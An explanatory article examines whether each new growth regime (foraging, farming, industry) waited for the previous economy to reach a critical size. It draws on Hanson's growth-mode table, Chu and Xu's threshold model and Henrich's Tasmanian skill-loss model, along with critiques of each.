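# Enabling-scale thresholds: does each new kind of economic growth wait for the last one to reach a critical size?

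## What does it mean to say that a new kind of growth waits for a critical scale?

An enabling-scale threshold is a size, density or output of the existing economy below which a new and faster kind of growth cannot start, or is very unlikely to. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the idea around 2000 in work on all of human economic history. Growth has sped up enormously over that history, and most of the acceleration seems to have happened in a couple of fairly short episodes. Thresholds are one explanation for the timing of those episodes.

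For nearly all of the last two million years, humans and their near-human ancestors lived by foraging, or hunting and gathering wild food. About 10,000 years ago, some of them began to farm. Industry took hold a few hundred years ago, first in England. According to *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book about a future economy of emulated brains, foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50 people, farmers lived in communities of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in metropolitan regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Foraging, farming and industry are growth regimes, meaning long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate by one main way of producing. Hanson calls them "growth modes".

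Economists usually compare growth regimes by world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. No one recorded output in the Stone Age, so they infer early world product from population. This inference relies on the Malthusian trap, in which better tools or new land feed more children, the extra people crowd the land, and income per person falls back to its old level. While the trap holds, population is a fair proxy for what the economy can produce. The trap also works in reverse, with income per person rising when population falls. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, mentions the common view that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. Wealth has grown faster than population for a sustained period only in the last century or two.

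The other basic quantity is the doubling time, which is how long an economy takes to double at its current growth rate. A doubling time of 15 years means growth of nearly 5 per cent a year, while one of 900 years means less than a tenth of one per cent a year, too slow for anyone to have noticed.

### Hanson's table of regimes

The figures usually quoted come from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The paper exists in several versions, and the figures below are from the revision of 3 May 2000. Hanson took the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, replaced the oldest ones, and expressed them all in units of one person living at subsistence. The resulting series has 54 data points from 2 million BC to the present.

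He fitted the series in two ways. In the first, world product is a sum of terms, each growing at its own constant rate, so a small, fast-growing term eventually overtakes a large, slow-growing one. In the second, he combined an old term x and a new term y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which is ordinary addition when a = 1. The new term takes over suddenly when a is large and gradually when a is near zero. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry, so farming displaced foraging fairly abruptly, while industry and farming overlapped and reinforced each other.

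| Regime | Doubling time (sum / blend) | Became the larger part (sum / blend) | Doublings of world product (sum / blend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 / 224,000 years | 2 million BC (start of the series) | 8.7 / 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 / 909 years | 4700 BC / 4856 BC | 7.5 / 7.6 |
| Unnamed extra term | 58 years / none | 1730 / none | 3.2 / none |
| Industry | 15 / 6.3 years | 1903 / AD 2020 | over 6.3 / over 9.2 |

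The foraging economy grew about 400-fold and the farming economy a little under 200-fold before a faster kind of growth overtook each. Hanson rounds both figures to "a factor of a few hundred" in the abstract of the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum cannot otherwise reproduce such a slow transition.

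The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is less reliable than some of the other numbers, because it is a projection of where growth was heading and growth has not been that fast so far. The blended fit implies that world product should have doubled in about 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but by Roodman's figures it took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

The foraging row is the least certain. Only two of the 54 data points are older than 10,000 BC, one of about 10,000 people at 2 million BC and one of half a million at around 750,000 BC. Roodman objects to both. The older figure comes from genetic evidence and estimates the breeding population from which living people descend, not the number of humans then alive. The other seems to contain an arithmetic error. Its stated density and area give 9.65 million people, which is more than twice the usual estimate for the eve of farming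 and would leave no forager growth to explain. Roodman instead uses an older series by Edward Deevey, which starts with 125,000 people at 1 million BC. Growing from there to 4 million takes five doublings in about a million years, or one every 200,000 years. The pace of forager growth is therefore much the same in either series, but the number of doublings depends on the starting date.

### How large were the old economies?

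Hanson usually puts the population at the start of farming at about 4 million, as in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Roodman's series implies the same number, since it has a world product of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC at $400 a head. The two figures don't independently confirm each other, because both men rely on the same atlas of population history. Roodman notes that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but also that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's survey of six such datasets, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". Roodman adopts error bands of plus or minus 100 per cent for 10,000 BC and 25 per cent for 1700.

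The table gives a rough number for industry. Four million doubled seven and a half times is a little over 700 million, so the farming economy of 1730 had an output of about 700 to 750 million subsistence incomes. The population would be smaller than that to the extent that people lived above subsistence.

The dates in the table also need care because they mark when a new regime became the larger part of the economy, and, as Hanson notes, it must have started well before that. Populations living on domesticated plants and animals had been growing for several millennia by 5000 BC. For industry, Hanson tentatively suggests that the early growth shows up in science, where the number of journals doubled about every 15 years from about 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. A threshold, if there is one, applies to when this small, fast-growing sector starts. The old economies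 grew so slowly that using an earlier date changes the estimate of their size very little. The farming economy was only about 6 per cent smaller in 1650 than in 1730.

### Why did faster growth not come sooner?

Hanson's puzzle is why people spent two million years doubling their economy every 230,000 years if they were capable of doubling it every 900, and why farmers grew slowly for so long if they were capable of industry's faster growth. His curve-fitting does not solve it. Roodman points out that a sum of exponential terms in effect assumes that the beginnings of every later regime were already present among our ape-like ancestors and needed only time to grow to a visible size. That cannot be literally true. The farming part of the economy supported about 4 million people in 4700 BC. If we halve that number every 860 years going backwards, it falls below one person at around 24,000 BC.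 So something caused farming to begin after that date, and something had kept it from beginning earlier.

Hanson thought that perhaps the simplest explanation was "minimum scale effects", meaning that a new growth regime is not possible in an economy below a certain size, density or technology level. He described the world economy's growth rate, plotted against its size, as looking roughly like a staircase. On this explanation, each higher step is a way of growing that nobody could use until the economy was large enough.

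He restated the idea in a short essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list under the title *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. In the essay, each regime begins when the previous one reaches "a certain enabling scale". Culture may have had to wait for large enough brains, farming for a dense enough population of hunters, and industry for enough farmers. *The Age of Em* adds a reason: each regime spreads innovations through a faster channel than the last, and each channel needs an economy of some minimum size to support it.

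"Technology level" fits poorly in Hanson's list. No one can farm without knowing how to raise crops or animals, or run a steam engine before there are steam engines. If technology counts as scale, the threshold account becomes hard to refute and explains little, because it says only that a new regime requires its own techniques. The interesting claim is about the number of people, how closely they live together or how much they produce. Hanson's wording is sometimes looser. His list of factors that may have set off industry in England ranges from travel costs and the savings rate to how well experts knew one another. In the 2008 article he concedes that economists do not know precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose.

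In another version, an economy of any size can find a new growth regime, but finding one takes luck, and the number of attempts is proportional to the economy's size. Hanson observes that this version also predicts a transition at roughly some predetermined scale.

If the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to the size of the economy, the breakthrough can come at a wide range of sizes. Suppose the chance in any year is λN, where N is the size of the economy and λ is a small constant, and N grows at a steady rate g from a small beginning. The probability that the economy reaches size N with no breakthrough is then about e^(−λN/g). The average size at the breakthrough is g/λ, but the middle 80 per cent of outcomes run from about a tenth of that average to 2.3 times the average. That range spans almost four and a half doublings, which is a million years of growth at the foragers' rate or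 nearly 4,000 years at the farmers' rate.

The formula has a further consequence. A fast-growing economy spends less time at each size, so it should get larger before its luck comes in. Farming grew about 270 times as fast as foraging. If λ was the same for both, one would expect the farming economy to be some 270 times as large at its transition as the foraging economy was at its own, and the table gives about 180. In other words, each discovery took a similar amount of human living: about 1.3 trillion person-years of foraging and 0.9 trillion of farming. The birth counts that Hanson cites in *The Age of Em* point the same way, with 50 to 100 billion people born between 10,000 years ago and 1750 and a similar number of near-humans in the million or so years before. Two cases are very few, and there is no particular reason for λ to be equal for two such different discoveries. Still, luck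 in proportion to numbers could have produced these two transitions without any threshold at all. (Nor is it settled that there were distinct regimes in the first place: in Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth*, continuous acceleration remains a live alternative.)

### Four claims about scale

"Growth waited for scale" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

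It can mean that scale was necessary, so no economy below a given size could have made the change. Hanson's "simply not possible" makes this claim. A single small, isolated population that took up farming or industry by its own efforts would refute any such threshold above its size.

The claim can mean that scale was sufficient, so that once an economy was large enough, the new kind of growth soon followed. A large, dense population that went thousands of years without such a change would be evidence against this. Hanson does not assert sufficiency in his passage on minimum scale, but he goes on to project the date of a future transition from the size of the economy, which requires assuming something close to it.

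A third possibility is that scale fixed the date. This requires scale to have been the last condition met. If foragers were already dense enough by 50,000 BC but some other obstacle delayed farming for another 40,000 years, scale could have been necessary without explaining the timing. The date is also hard to test, because a forager population that doubles every 230,000 years grows by only about 6 per cent in 20,000 years, and no estimate of ancient population is nearly that accurate. So a threshold in world population could not date the start of farming to within 20,000 years, even if it were real. Industry is a better test because the farming population doubled about every 900 years, so an error of 25 per cent in its estimated size shifts the predicted date by only about 300 years.

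The weakest claim is that scale only raised the odds of the change. Because this version allows for luck, no single case can refute it. The evidence would count against it if larger or denser populations made the change no earlier, on average, than small and sparse ones.

### Total numbers or local density

In Hanson's 2004 essay, hunters must be "dense enough" and there must be "enough" farmers before the next kind of growth can begin. Density and number are different quantities, and his table measures neither directly. It tracks world product, which for foragers is in effect the number of people on Earth.

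World population can rise while density stays the same everywhere, as it does when foragers spread into empty country. Density can also rise in one valley without visibly changing the world total. Deevey treated about 85 million square kilometres as inhabited at 300,000 BC. Four million people spread evenly over that area would have had about 21 square kilometres each, or 400 to 1,000 for a band of 20 to 50. But people were not spread evenly, and those who first planted crops may have lived at many times the average density. If what matters is how many people the local land has to feed, the world total is almost irrelevant.

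If a larger population matters because more people might hit on a useful idea, then only people in contact with one another should be counted together. Roodman considered fitting his model separately to Eurasia, Africa and the Americas, because before about 1500 they were not yet part of one integrated world, but the data were too thin. Eurasia dominates the world figures throughout, so leaving out the other continents changes the total little. Separating the continents matters more for explaining why farming or industry began in one place and not another, since a forager in the Americas added to the world's 4 million people without adding to the ideas available in Eurasia.

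## How could too small a population block farming or industry?

Too small a population could block farming and industry for different reasons. Farming may be worthwhile only when people are so crowded that foraging yields little for the effort, while industry may need enough customers to share the cost of setting it up. Chu and Xu (2024), in *From Neolithic Revolution to industrialization*, put both ideas into one mathematical model, in which a society begins as foragers, takes up farming if its population passes one threshold, and takes up industry if it passes another. Its population can also stop growing before it reaches either threshold.

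The numbers below illustrate the model. They are invented and their units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between results are meaningful.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of people | varies |
| Z | land | 100 |
| l | labour per person | 1 |
| θ | productivity of foraging | 1 |
| φ | productivity of farming | 1.2 |
| γ, α | weight of labour, as against land, in foraging and in farming | 0.5 each |
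| ρ | land a farmer uses per unit of labour while land is plentiful | 0.25 |
| A | productivity of industry | 2 |
| δ | fixed cost of industry, in units of labour | 1,360 |

### Why sparse foragers would not farm

Foragers share a territory, so each added worker adds less food than the one before. Food per forager is θl^γ(Z/N)^(1−γ), which equals 10/√N with these values. Each forager gets 1 unit in a population of 100, 0.67 in a population of 225, and 0.5 in a population of 400. Early farmers do not crowd one another while there is spare land to clear, so each gets φρ^(1−α)l, or 0.6, however many farmers there are.

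Farming is therefore the worse choice when people are few and the better one when they are many. The two pay equally when

N = (θ / φρ^(1−α))^(1/(1−γ)) × Z/l

which comes to about 278 people. Since the threshold is proportional to land, it is really a density, of 2.78 people per unit of land. Above it, people divide their time between the two activities and food per person stays at 0.6. At 400 people the farmers have taken all the land (N = Z/ρl). From then on extra farmers do crowd one another, and food per person falls again, as 12/√N.

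*From Foraging to Farming*, a survey by Weisdorf (2003), shows that most economic theories of the origin of farming rest on this comparison between foraging and farming. In these theories, people take up farming only if foraging gets worse, farming gets better or the population grows. Weisdorf also points out that foragers do not suffer from crowding while they can still move into empty land.

Chu and Xu assume that people know how to farm before farming is worth their while. That seems reasonable. *Stone Age Economics* (Weisdorf, 2003) cites the archaeologist Charles Redman, who puts the gap between the first domestication in a region and heavy reliance on farmed food at several hundred to several thousand years. Foragers in northern Germany lived within 125 miles of farmers for 1,300 years before they took up farming. Ignorance can hardly explain that delay. Low population density could,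 but so could crops that grew badly further north, or reluctance to work longer hours.

The threshold also depends on who owns the game. In the model, foragers share their catch, so someone deciding whether to farm compares farming with an average share and ignores that one fewer hunter leaves more for the rest. A group that managed its territory like a single owner would count that benefit and, with the same numbers, start farming at about 115 people. Over longer periods, common ownership may instead encourage farming. Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1977 that bands overhunt game they hold in common, so foraging deteriorates, while farmers can keep outsiders off their fields and have a reason to improve them. Weisdorf reports the objection that foragers might also have claimed exclusive territories.

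People may not compare their options so finely. *Optimization Theories of the Transition from Foraging to Agriculture* considers satisficing, in which people keep doing what they are doing as long as it gives them enough. Satisficers would keep foraging after their population passed 278, until their food fell below what they considered enough.

A long delay followed by an abrupt shift to farming is not by itself evidence of a population threshold, because a model with a constant population can produce the same pattern. In Weisdorf's model, in *Stone Age Economics*, techniques that yield more food per acre also take more time to learn. People value their leisure, so they take up farming only once it is productive enough to support craftsmen, whose goods make up for the lost leisure, and to cover the cost of collecting and sharing out the food. Techniques slowly improve until they reach that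 point, and then the society jumps to farming. Weisdorf admits that the model cannot explain why population density rose so much with farming.

### Why industry needs enough customers

A society must put a fixed amount of labour, δ units, into setting up and running its factories before they produce anything. The idea comes from *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989), which argues that when foreign trade is expensive, a country can industrialise profitably only if its own customers buy enough to cover the set-up costs.

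In Chu and Xu's version, industrial output per person is A(l − δ/N). With 1,360 people the fixed cost would absorb all their labour and leave nothing. The industrial threshold, N_I, is the population at which industry gives each person as much as farming does:

φl^α(Z/N)^(1−α) = A(l − δ/N)

With a population of 1,600, farming and industry would each give 0.3 per person. With 13,600, farming would give about 0.1 per person and industry 1.8. As the population grows, crowding makes farmers poorer, but industrial workers get richer because more people share the fixed cost.

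N here is the number of customers who can get one another's goods cheaply, so better roads or closer links between cities can raise it even if the population doesn't grow. Murphy and colleagues think industrialisation needs a leading sector, such as farming or exports, to provide the first demand for manufactures. They think the income from that sector has to be widely spread, because ordinary families with a little money to spare will buy factory cloth, while a few rich landowners will buy luxuries. Two countries with the same population could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold.

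In an appendix, Chu and Xu replace the society-wide choice with firms that must recover the fixed cost from the margin between their prices and their wage costs. If firms charge twice their wage costs, the population threshold in the example rises from 1,600 to 2,720. At populations between those two thresholds, industry would make people richer on average, but every firm would lose money.

*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) describes several ways firms can help one another by industrialising together. A factory that pays high wages creates customers for other factories, even if it loses money itself. Each firm that sends its goods by rail helps to pay for the railway. A country might have plenty of people and still not industrialise, because no firm gains by industrialising first.

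But a small population can be the obstacle only if the fixed cost is very large. In the example, it takes up 85 per cent of everyone's labour at the threshold. More generally, if without the fixed cost industrial workers would produce k times as much as farmers, that cost must take up 1 − 1/k of all labour at the threshold, which is half even when k is only 2. No single cotton mill needed half a nation's labour, so the argument is much more plausible for costs that many industries share, such as railways and ports.

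Some modern evidence suggests that market size matters. Reed (2023), writing with Pinelopi Goldberg, finds that the size of a country's domestic market substantially affects whether it achieves sustained poverty reduction, defined as a continuous five-year fall in the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day. But developing countries today can adopt technology that already exists elsewhere, so the finding is better evidence about how industry spreads than about how it first began.

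### What happens when population responds to income

Chu and Xu next let income determine the size of families. The number of children each adult has equals income multiplied by σ/β (the fertility ratio), where σ measures how much people want children and β is the cost of a child. When income equals β/σ, each adult has one child and the population stays level. This is the Malthusian trap, and the fertility ratio determines the size at which the population levels off.

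| Fertility ratio σ/β | Income at which population stays level | Most people that foraging could sustain | Most people that farming could sustain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 225 | none take it up | foraging, short of 278 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 900 | 1,296 | farming, short of 1,600 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1,600 | 2,304 | industry |

The first society stops growing 53 people short of the farming threshold of 278 and never farms. The second passes that threshold but stops growing at 1,296 farmers, short of the 1,600 needed for industry. The third is still growing by 20 per cent a generation when it reaches 1,600, and industry takes over. It reaches that size by being poorer, with 0.3 units per person at the industrial threshold, less than half of what the first society's permanent foragers have.

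After that the model becomes unrealistic. Industrial incomes rise, so families keep growing, and with these numbers the population would eventually multiply eightfold every generation. *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024) describes how parents in real industrial countries instead had fewer children and spent more on educating each one.

The model also reaches its thresholds far too quickly to explain the long wait for farming. Starting with 100 people, the third society passes both thresholds in four generations. With γ at 0.5, foragers close half the proportional gap between their present number and their limit in each generation. Even with γ at 0.9, they would close half the gap in about seven generations. But in Hanson's table, real foragers took 230,000 years to double, so they must have been close to their limit nearly all the time, while the limit rose slowly.

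So on this account, when farming began depends on slow changes in what the model holds fixed, such as tools, crops, usable land and the cost of children. Population passes the threshold soon after one of those changes makes it possible.

### Why more foragers may not bring farming closer

In Chu and Xu's model, neither better hunting tools nor new territory brings farming any closer once the population has had time to adjust, though these are the obvious reasons for the foragers' limit to have risen.

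The society with a fertility ratio of 1.5 can sustain 225 foragers and needs 278 for farming. If its land doubles, it can sustain 450 foragers, but the threshold also doubles, to 556. If its hunting improves by a tenth, it can sustain 272, but foraging is now more attractive and the threshold goes up to 336. In all three cases the population is 81 per cent of what farming requires. The ratio of the foragers' limit to the threshold is

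(σφρ^(1−α)l / β)^(1/(1−γ))

and neither θ nor Z appears in it. The foraging economy grew about 400-fold on Hanson's figures. If better hunting and new land account for all of that growth, then in this model it did nothing to prepare the way for farming.

More productive farming does lower the threshold. Suppose φ rises from 1.2 to 1.4 because people find a more productive wild grass. The threshold drops to 204, so the 225 foragers start to farm. Their population then grows by 5 per cent a generation until land runs short, and levels off at 441, with income back at 0.67. An archaeologist who found farming and a denser population together might well conclude that crowding had led to farming, when the reverse was true. A lower cost of raising children, or a stronger wish to have them, would also lead people to farm, but by raising the population to the threshold, so density would be the immediate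 cause and not the root cause.

In this model, total size matters in its own right for industry but not for farming, because industry has a fixed cost that stays the same however large the country is. Doubling the land of the society that stopped at 1,296 farmers lets it sustain 2,592, while the industrial threshold rises only from 1,600 to about 1,711, so the society industrialises.

Better farming helps industry for a similar reason. With a fixed population, it would delay industry by giving people less reason to leave the land. If population grows in response, raising φ from 1.2 to 1.4 lifts the industrial threshold slightly, to 1,644, but raises the number of farmers by more, from 1,296 to 1,764.

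These results depend on the assumption that foraging and farming skills are separate and that neither depends on population. Chu and Xu took the farming part of their model from the economists Luis Locay and Matthew Baker, who did not treat foraging skills, farming skills and population as entirely separate.

In Locay's 1989 model, which Weisdorf explains in detail, households choose how much to move around. Moving saves long walks to distant hunting grounds, but it makes farming and raising children harder. As land per household shrinks, households gain less from moving, so they settle down. Children are then easier to raise, so parents may have more of them even though land is getting scarcer, which adds to the crowding and favours farming further. In this version, crowding changes β, one of the quantities that matter in Chu and Xu's model.

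Baker (2005), in *Technological Progress, Population Growth, Property Rights, and the Transition to Agriculture*, lets technology depend on population and assumes that general technology helps farming more than foraging. If larger forager populations improved that technology, or small ones lost skills they had once had, a larger total population could bring farming closer. He fitted the model to data on 186 pre-modern societies and attributed roughly 40 per cent of the technological sophistication of farming societies to this kind of self-reinforcing growth. The effect did not appear to be important among hunter-gatherers. This counts against the idea that foragers needed numbers to invent their way into farming, although recent foragers may be a poor guide to those of 10,000 BC.

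### The test on 94 countries

Chu and Xu test their model's claim that where farming would be more productive, people are more likely to adopt it and to industrialize. They cannot measure how productive farming would have been in prehistory, so they instead count the wild species that lived in what is now each country. The counts cover 33 kinds of large-seeded plants, including the ancestors of wheat and rice, and 14 large mammals suitable for domestication, such as goats, sheep and pigs. They combine the plant and animal counts into one index, which runs from −1.33 to 1.91 across 94 countries.

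The test has two stages. The first estimates how well the index predicts when farming began. The second estimates the effect of those predicted dates, instead of the actual ones, on the share of workers outside agriculture in 1991. The index serves as an instrument, meaning that it helps predict when farming began but should affect modern industry only through that date. Both stages control for differences between continents and for ruggedness, land area, fertile soil and distance from the coast.

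A one-point increase in the index is associated with farming starting about 1,040 years earlier and with a non-agricultural share of employment 8.3 percentage points higher. In smaller samples, Chu and Xu also find that the non-agricultural share of GDP was 7.2 points higher in 1980 and income per person was 21.5 per cent higher in 1950. They calculate these effects from rounded coefficients. When they regress each outcome directly on the index, they get 8.5 points for employment, 6.8 points for GDP and about 17 per cent for income.

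They take the similarity between the direct and two-stage estimates as a sign that the wild species affected industry mainly by bringing farming forward. The similarity cannot show this, because with a single instrument and the same controls, the two estimates must agree by algebra, apart from rounding. They would match even if the species had affected modern economies in other ways.

A larger problem for the threshold account is that the regressions contain no measure of population, past or present. They also fit a straight line, so they would not detect a critical size if there were one. An early start in farming could have helped later industry through writing, strong states or accumulated knowledge. Ola Olsson and Douglas Hibbs had already explained the same pattern with a model in which good wild species speed up the growth of knowledge, and the threshold is a level of knowledge. The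 regressions are decent evidence that good crops and animals gave some regions a lasting advantage, but they do not test whether that advantage came through population size.

One of the controls, land area, bears on size. In the model, more land should leave the date of farming unchanged and help industry. In the regressions, land area has no detectable effect on either. Only the farming result fits the model, but both results are weak evidence because modern borders have little to do with prehistoric territories or eighteenth-century markets.

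### Which transitions can a society undo?

A threshold matters more if a society that has crossed it cannot go back. Lenton and Scheffer distinguish two points in the shift to farming. The first is a critical density at which some farming becomes worthwhile alongside foraging. People can still return to full-time foraging if conditions change. Some historical societies did return, and others lived for long periods on a mixture of the two. The second point comes later, if the population grows beyond what foraging could feed. People can then no longer go back without losing much of their population. Lenton and Scheffer call this second step a "ratchet effect".

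The worked example can show both. If the herds thin out, so that θ falls from 1 to 0.8, the threshold drops to 178 and the 225 foragers begin to farm. But they now get only 0.6 units of food each, less than the 0.67 that keeps their numbers level, so the population shrinks by a tenth each generation. After three generations, 164 people remain and all of them are foragers again.

The group that found a better grass, by contrast, grew to 441 people on land that could sustain only 225 foragers, so it could not give up farming without losing about half its members.

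Even so, bad enough harvests would shrink that group and send it back to foraging. Lenton and Scheffer list several processes that could make people more likely to keep farming. Settled families can have more children, the children can help in the fields, and larger settled populations may improve their methods. Suppose that settling down makes children easier to raise and increases the fertility ratio from 1.5 to 2. If farm productivity then slips back from 1.4 to 1.2, the society keeps farming permanently, with 576 people. A neighbouring group with the same land and crops that had never settled would still consist of 225 foragers.

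It is uncertain how strong these processes were. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate of about 0.25, from Baker's later work, for the loop in which more farmers produce better methods and better methods feed more farmers. If this means that each gain leads to another a quarter as large, an initial gain of 1 levels off at a total of about 1.33. The loop could then make farming irreversible only in combination with the other processes.

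Some societies acquired farming without crossing the threshold themselves. Farming began independently at least six to ten times, and dense farming populations then spread into land where foragers were sparse. Lenton and Scheffer cite genetic evidence that this migration did more to spread farming in Europe than the copying of techniques. Svizzero and Tisdell (2015), in *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*, argue that foraging could remain a sensible choice long after farming had arrived, and that some foragers did well by trading with farmers. Local density could explain why foraging persisted, but world population could not, since by then it was far above what the first farmers had needed.

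In Chu and Xu's model, industry becomes self-sustaining more easily, without changes in family life. With a fertility ratio of 3, the society of 1,296 farmers stays as it is indefinitely. If migration or a merger with a neighbour ever raised its population above about 1,632, industrial incomes would be high enough to keep the population growing, which would spread the fixed cost over more people. The same land, techniques and desire for children can support either a stagnant farming society or a growing industrial one, depending on whether the population ever passed that threshold.

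## Did complex skills and tools need a minimum population?

The thresholds in Chu and Xu's model work through food and customers. Population size may also matter for learning, and people could have faced such a threshold long before farming. Modern humans evolved in Africa some 160,000 to 200,000 years ago, but lasting traditions of art, ornament and complicated equipment came much later. *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) dates this change, called the Upper Palaeolithic transition, to about 45,000 years ago in Europe and western Asia. People there began to make art, beads, bone pipes, fine stone blades and better hunting gear, and to carry materials over long distances. Many of these things had appeared in Africa 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but they vanished and did not return for good until about 40,000 years ago.

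Some researchers attribute the change to a mutation that improved the brain. But people had already begun to leave Africa by then, so the mutation would have had to spread around the world after they dispersed. It also would not explain the earlier African finds. Powell and colleagues think people had the ability all along but had too little contact with one another to retain what they learned.

### How a small group loses a skill

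Their work extends a model that Henrich built in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few tools. In the model, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few end up better, through luck or experiment. The larger the group, the better its best learner is likely to be, and the next generation copies that person.

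Someone who copies a teacher with skill level z most often ends up at z − α, and results scatter around that value by an amount that depends on β. (These are not the α and β of the farming model.) A skill that is hard to copy has a large α, and one that learners interpret in very different ways has a large β. Henrich assumes that the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail above its peak than below it. The average of this distribution is εβ above its most common value, where ε is about 0.577. The most skilled of N people is, on average, β ln N above the group's average.

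Each generation therefore starts from a teacher who is β ln N better than average and loses α − εβ in the copying. Average skill changes by

−α + β(ε + ln N)

per generation, which is positive only if N is larger than

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The critical number of learners is about 620 if α/β is 7 and about 1,670 if it is 8. Each skill has its own threshold, which rises steeply with the skill's difficulty. Raising α/β from 7 to 7.7 doubles the number of learners needed. Henrich did not measure α or β for any real skill, though he hoped archaeologists would do so by experiment.

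Suppose a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000. A skill with α/β of 8 goes from gaining 0.87β per generation to losing 0.52β. A skill with α/β of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. The group should therefore lose its hardest skills while it gets better at easier ones. Someone may reinvent a lost skill, but copying errors will degrade it again.

### What happened in Tasmania?

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were about 4,000 Tasmanians, with a toolkit of about 24 items in all. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net. Henrich left out children and the elderly, and halved the number of adults because men and women did different work. That left about 800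 learners for any one skill. On his formula, this is enough for skills with α/β up to about 7.3.

Bone tools are the best evidence that Tasmanians lost skills and didn't just fail to acquire them. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period, which fits the prediction that easier skills can improve while harder ones decay. The decline took more than 6,000 years from the time the island was isolated, but we can't use the model to judge whether that is too slow, because z has no units.

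Henrich argues that the missing tools would have been worth making in Tasmania, because the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place, had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence that such equipment is useful on a cold coast, but weaker evidence that population explains the difference, since the two places differed in other ways.

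Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the facts of the Tasmanian case. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to make, though Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women had to swim alongside and pull. Henrich also thought that Tasmanians had once fished and then stopped, but the old fish bones used as evidence of fishing may have come from the stomachs of seals.

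If Vaesen and colleagues are right about the bone points, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. The island's lack of boomerangs and spear-throwers would still need explaining. But if Tasmanians never had them, we don't need a threshold to explain the difference, because the mainland had more people and more people invent more things. Differences in population may also explain differences in technology between continents.

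### Total population or contact between groups?

Henrich's N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be far larger or smaller than the number living in one place. Powell and colleagues simulated this over 100 generations by placing 100 groups on a map and letting people migrate between them. Children learned first from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult.

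Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference to skill. Skill depended instead on how densely the groups were packed and how far people moved. When one half of the map had ten times as many groups per unit area as the other, its people stayed more skilled, even though the halves shared an open border. Longer-range migration had the same effect as larger groups, and it helped most with the hardest skills. If this is right, world population is a poor guide to when complex culture could begin.

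They then looked for a critical density in real populations. They used an estimate, based on modern DNA, that Europe had about 2,900 breeding people 45,000 years ago, or one for every 3,000 square kilometres. They treated this as the density that complex culture needs and estimated when other regions had reached it.

| Region | Reached the European density (years ago) | Modern behaviour appears (years ago) |
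|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45,000 (by assumption) | 45,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | scattered finds from about 90,000, lasting from about 40,000 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | roughly 45,000 to 40,000 |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | 22,000 |

Africa and the Middle East fit reasonably well, but the two Asian regions are off by about 20,000 years. Powell and colleagues suggest that the method overestimates Asian populations, or that people in southern Asia moved around too little for their density to help them. The DNA estimates also show no fall in African population that would explain why complex culture disappeared there, though a single stretch of DNA might not reveal a crash followed by a recovery.

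Europe's estimated starting population is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 280 to 16,000 people. Vaesen and colleagues cite later estimates, based on many genes, that make the fit worse. In those estimates, Africa's population was shrinking when modern behaviour appeared there, and Europe's was at a historic low at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic. The DNA evidence therefore gives little support to the idea of a common critical density.

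### Does the result depend on whom people copy?

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that people copy the most skilled person. Many studies of small societies find that children learn mostly from their parents. If people learn only from their parents, or copy whatever is most common, simulations show no link between population size and skill. If they copy at random, the link holds only for some population sizes.

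Henrich had considered learning from parents in his original paper. Estimates of how much craft skill passes from parent to child ranged from 5 to 80 per cent, and he distrusted the methods behind the high ones. He also showed that if people copy the best a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes p times as fast but the threshold stays the same. His formula assumes that learning from parents loses no skill on average. If children lose skill when they copy their parents too, the threshold is roughly N*/p, because only those who copy the best raise skill. If half of learners copy the best, a threshold of 620 becomes about 1,240. A threshold therefore still exists when much learning is from parents, provided that some people also seek out the best.

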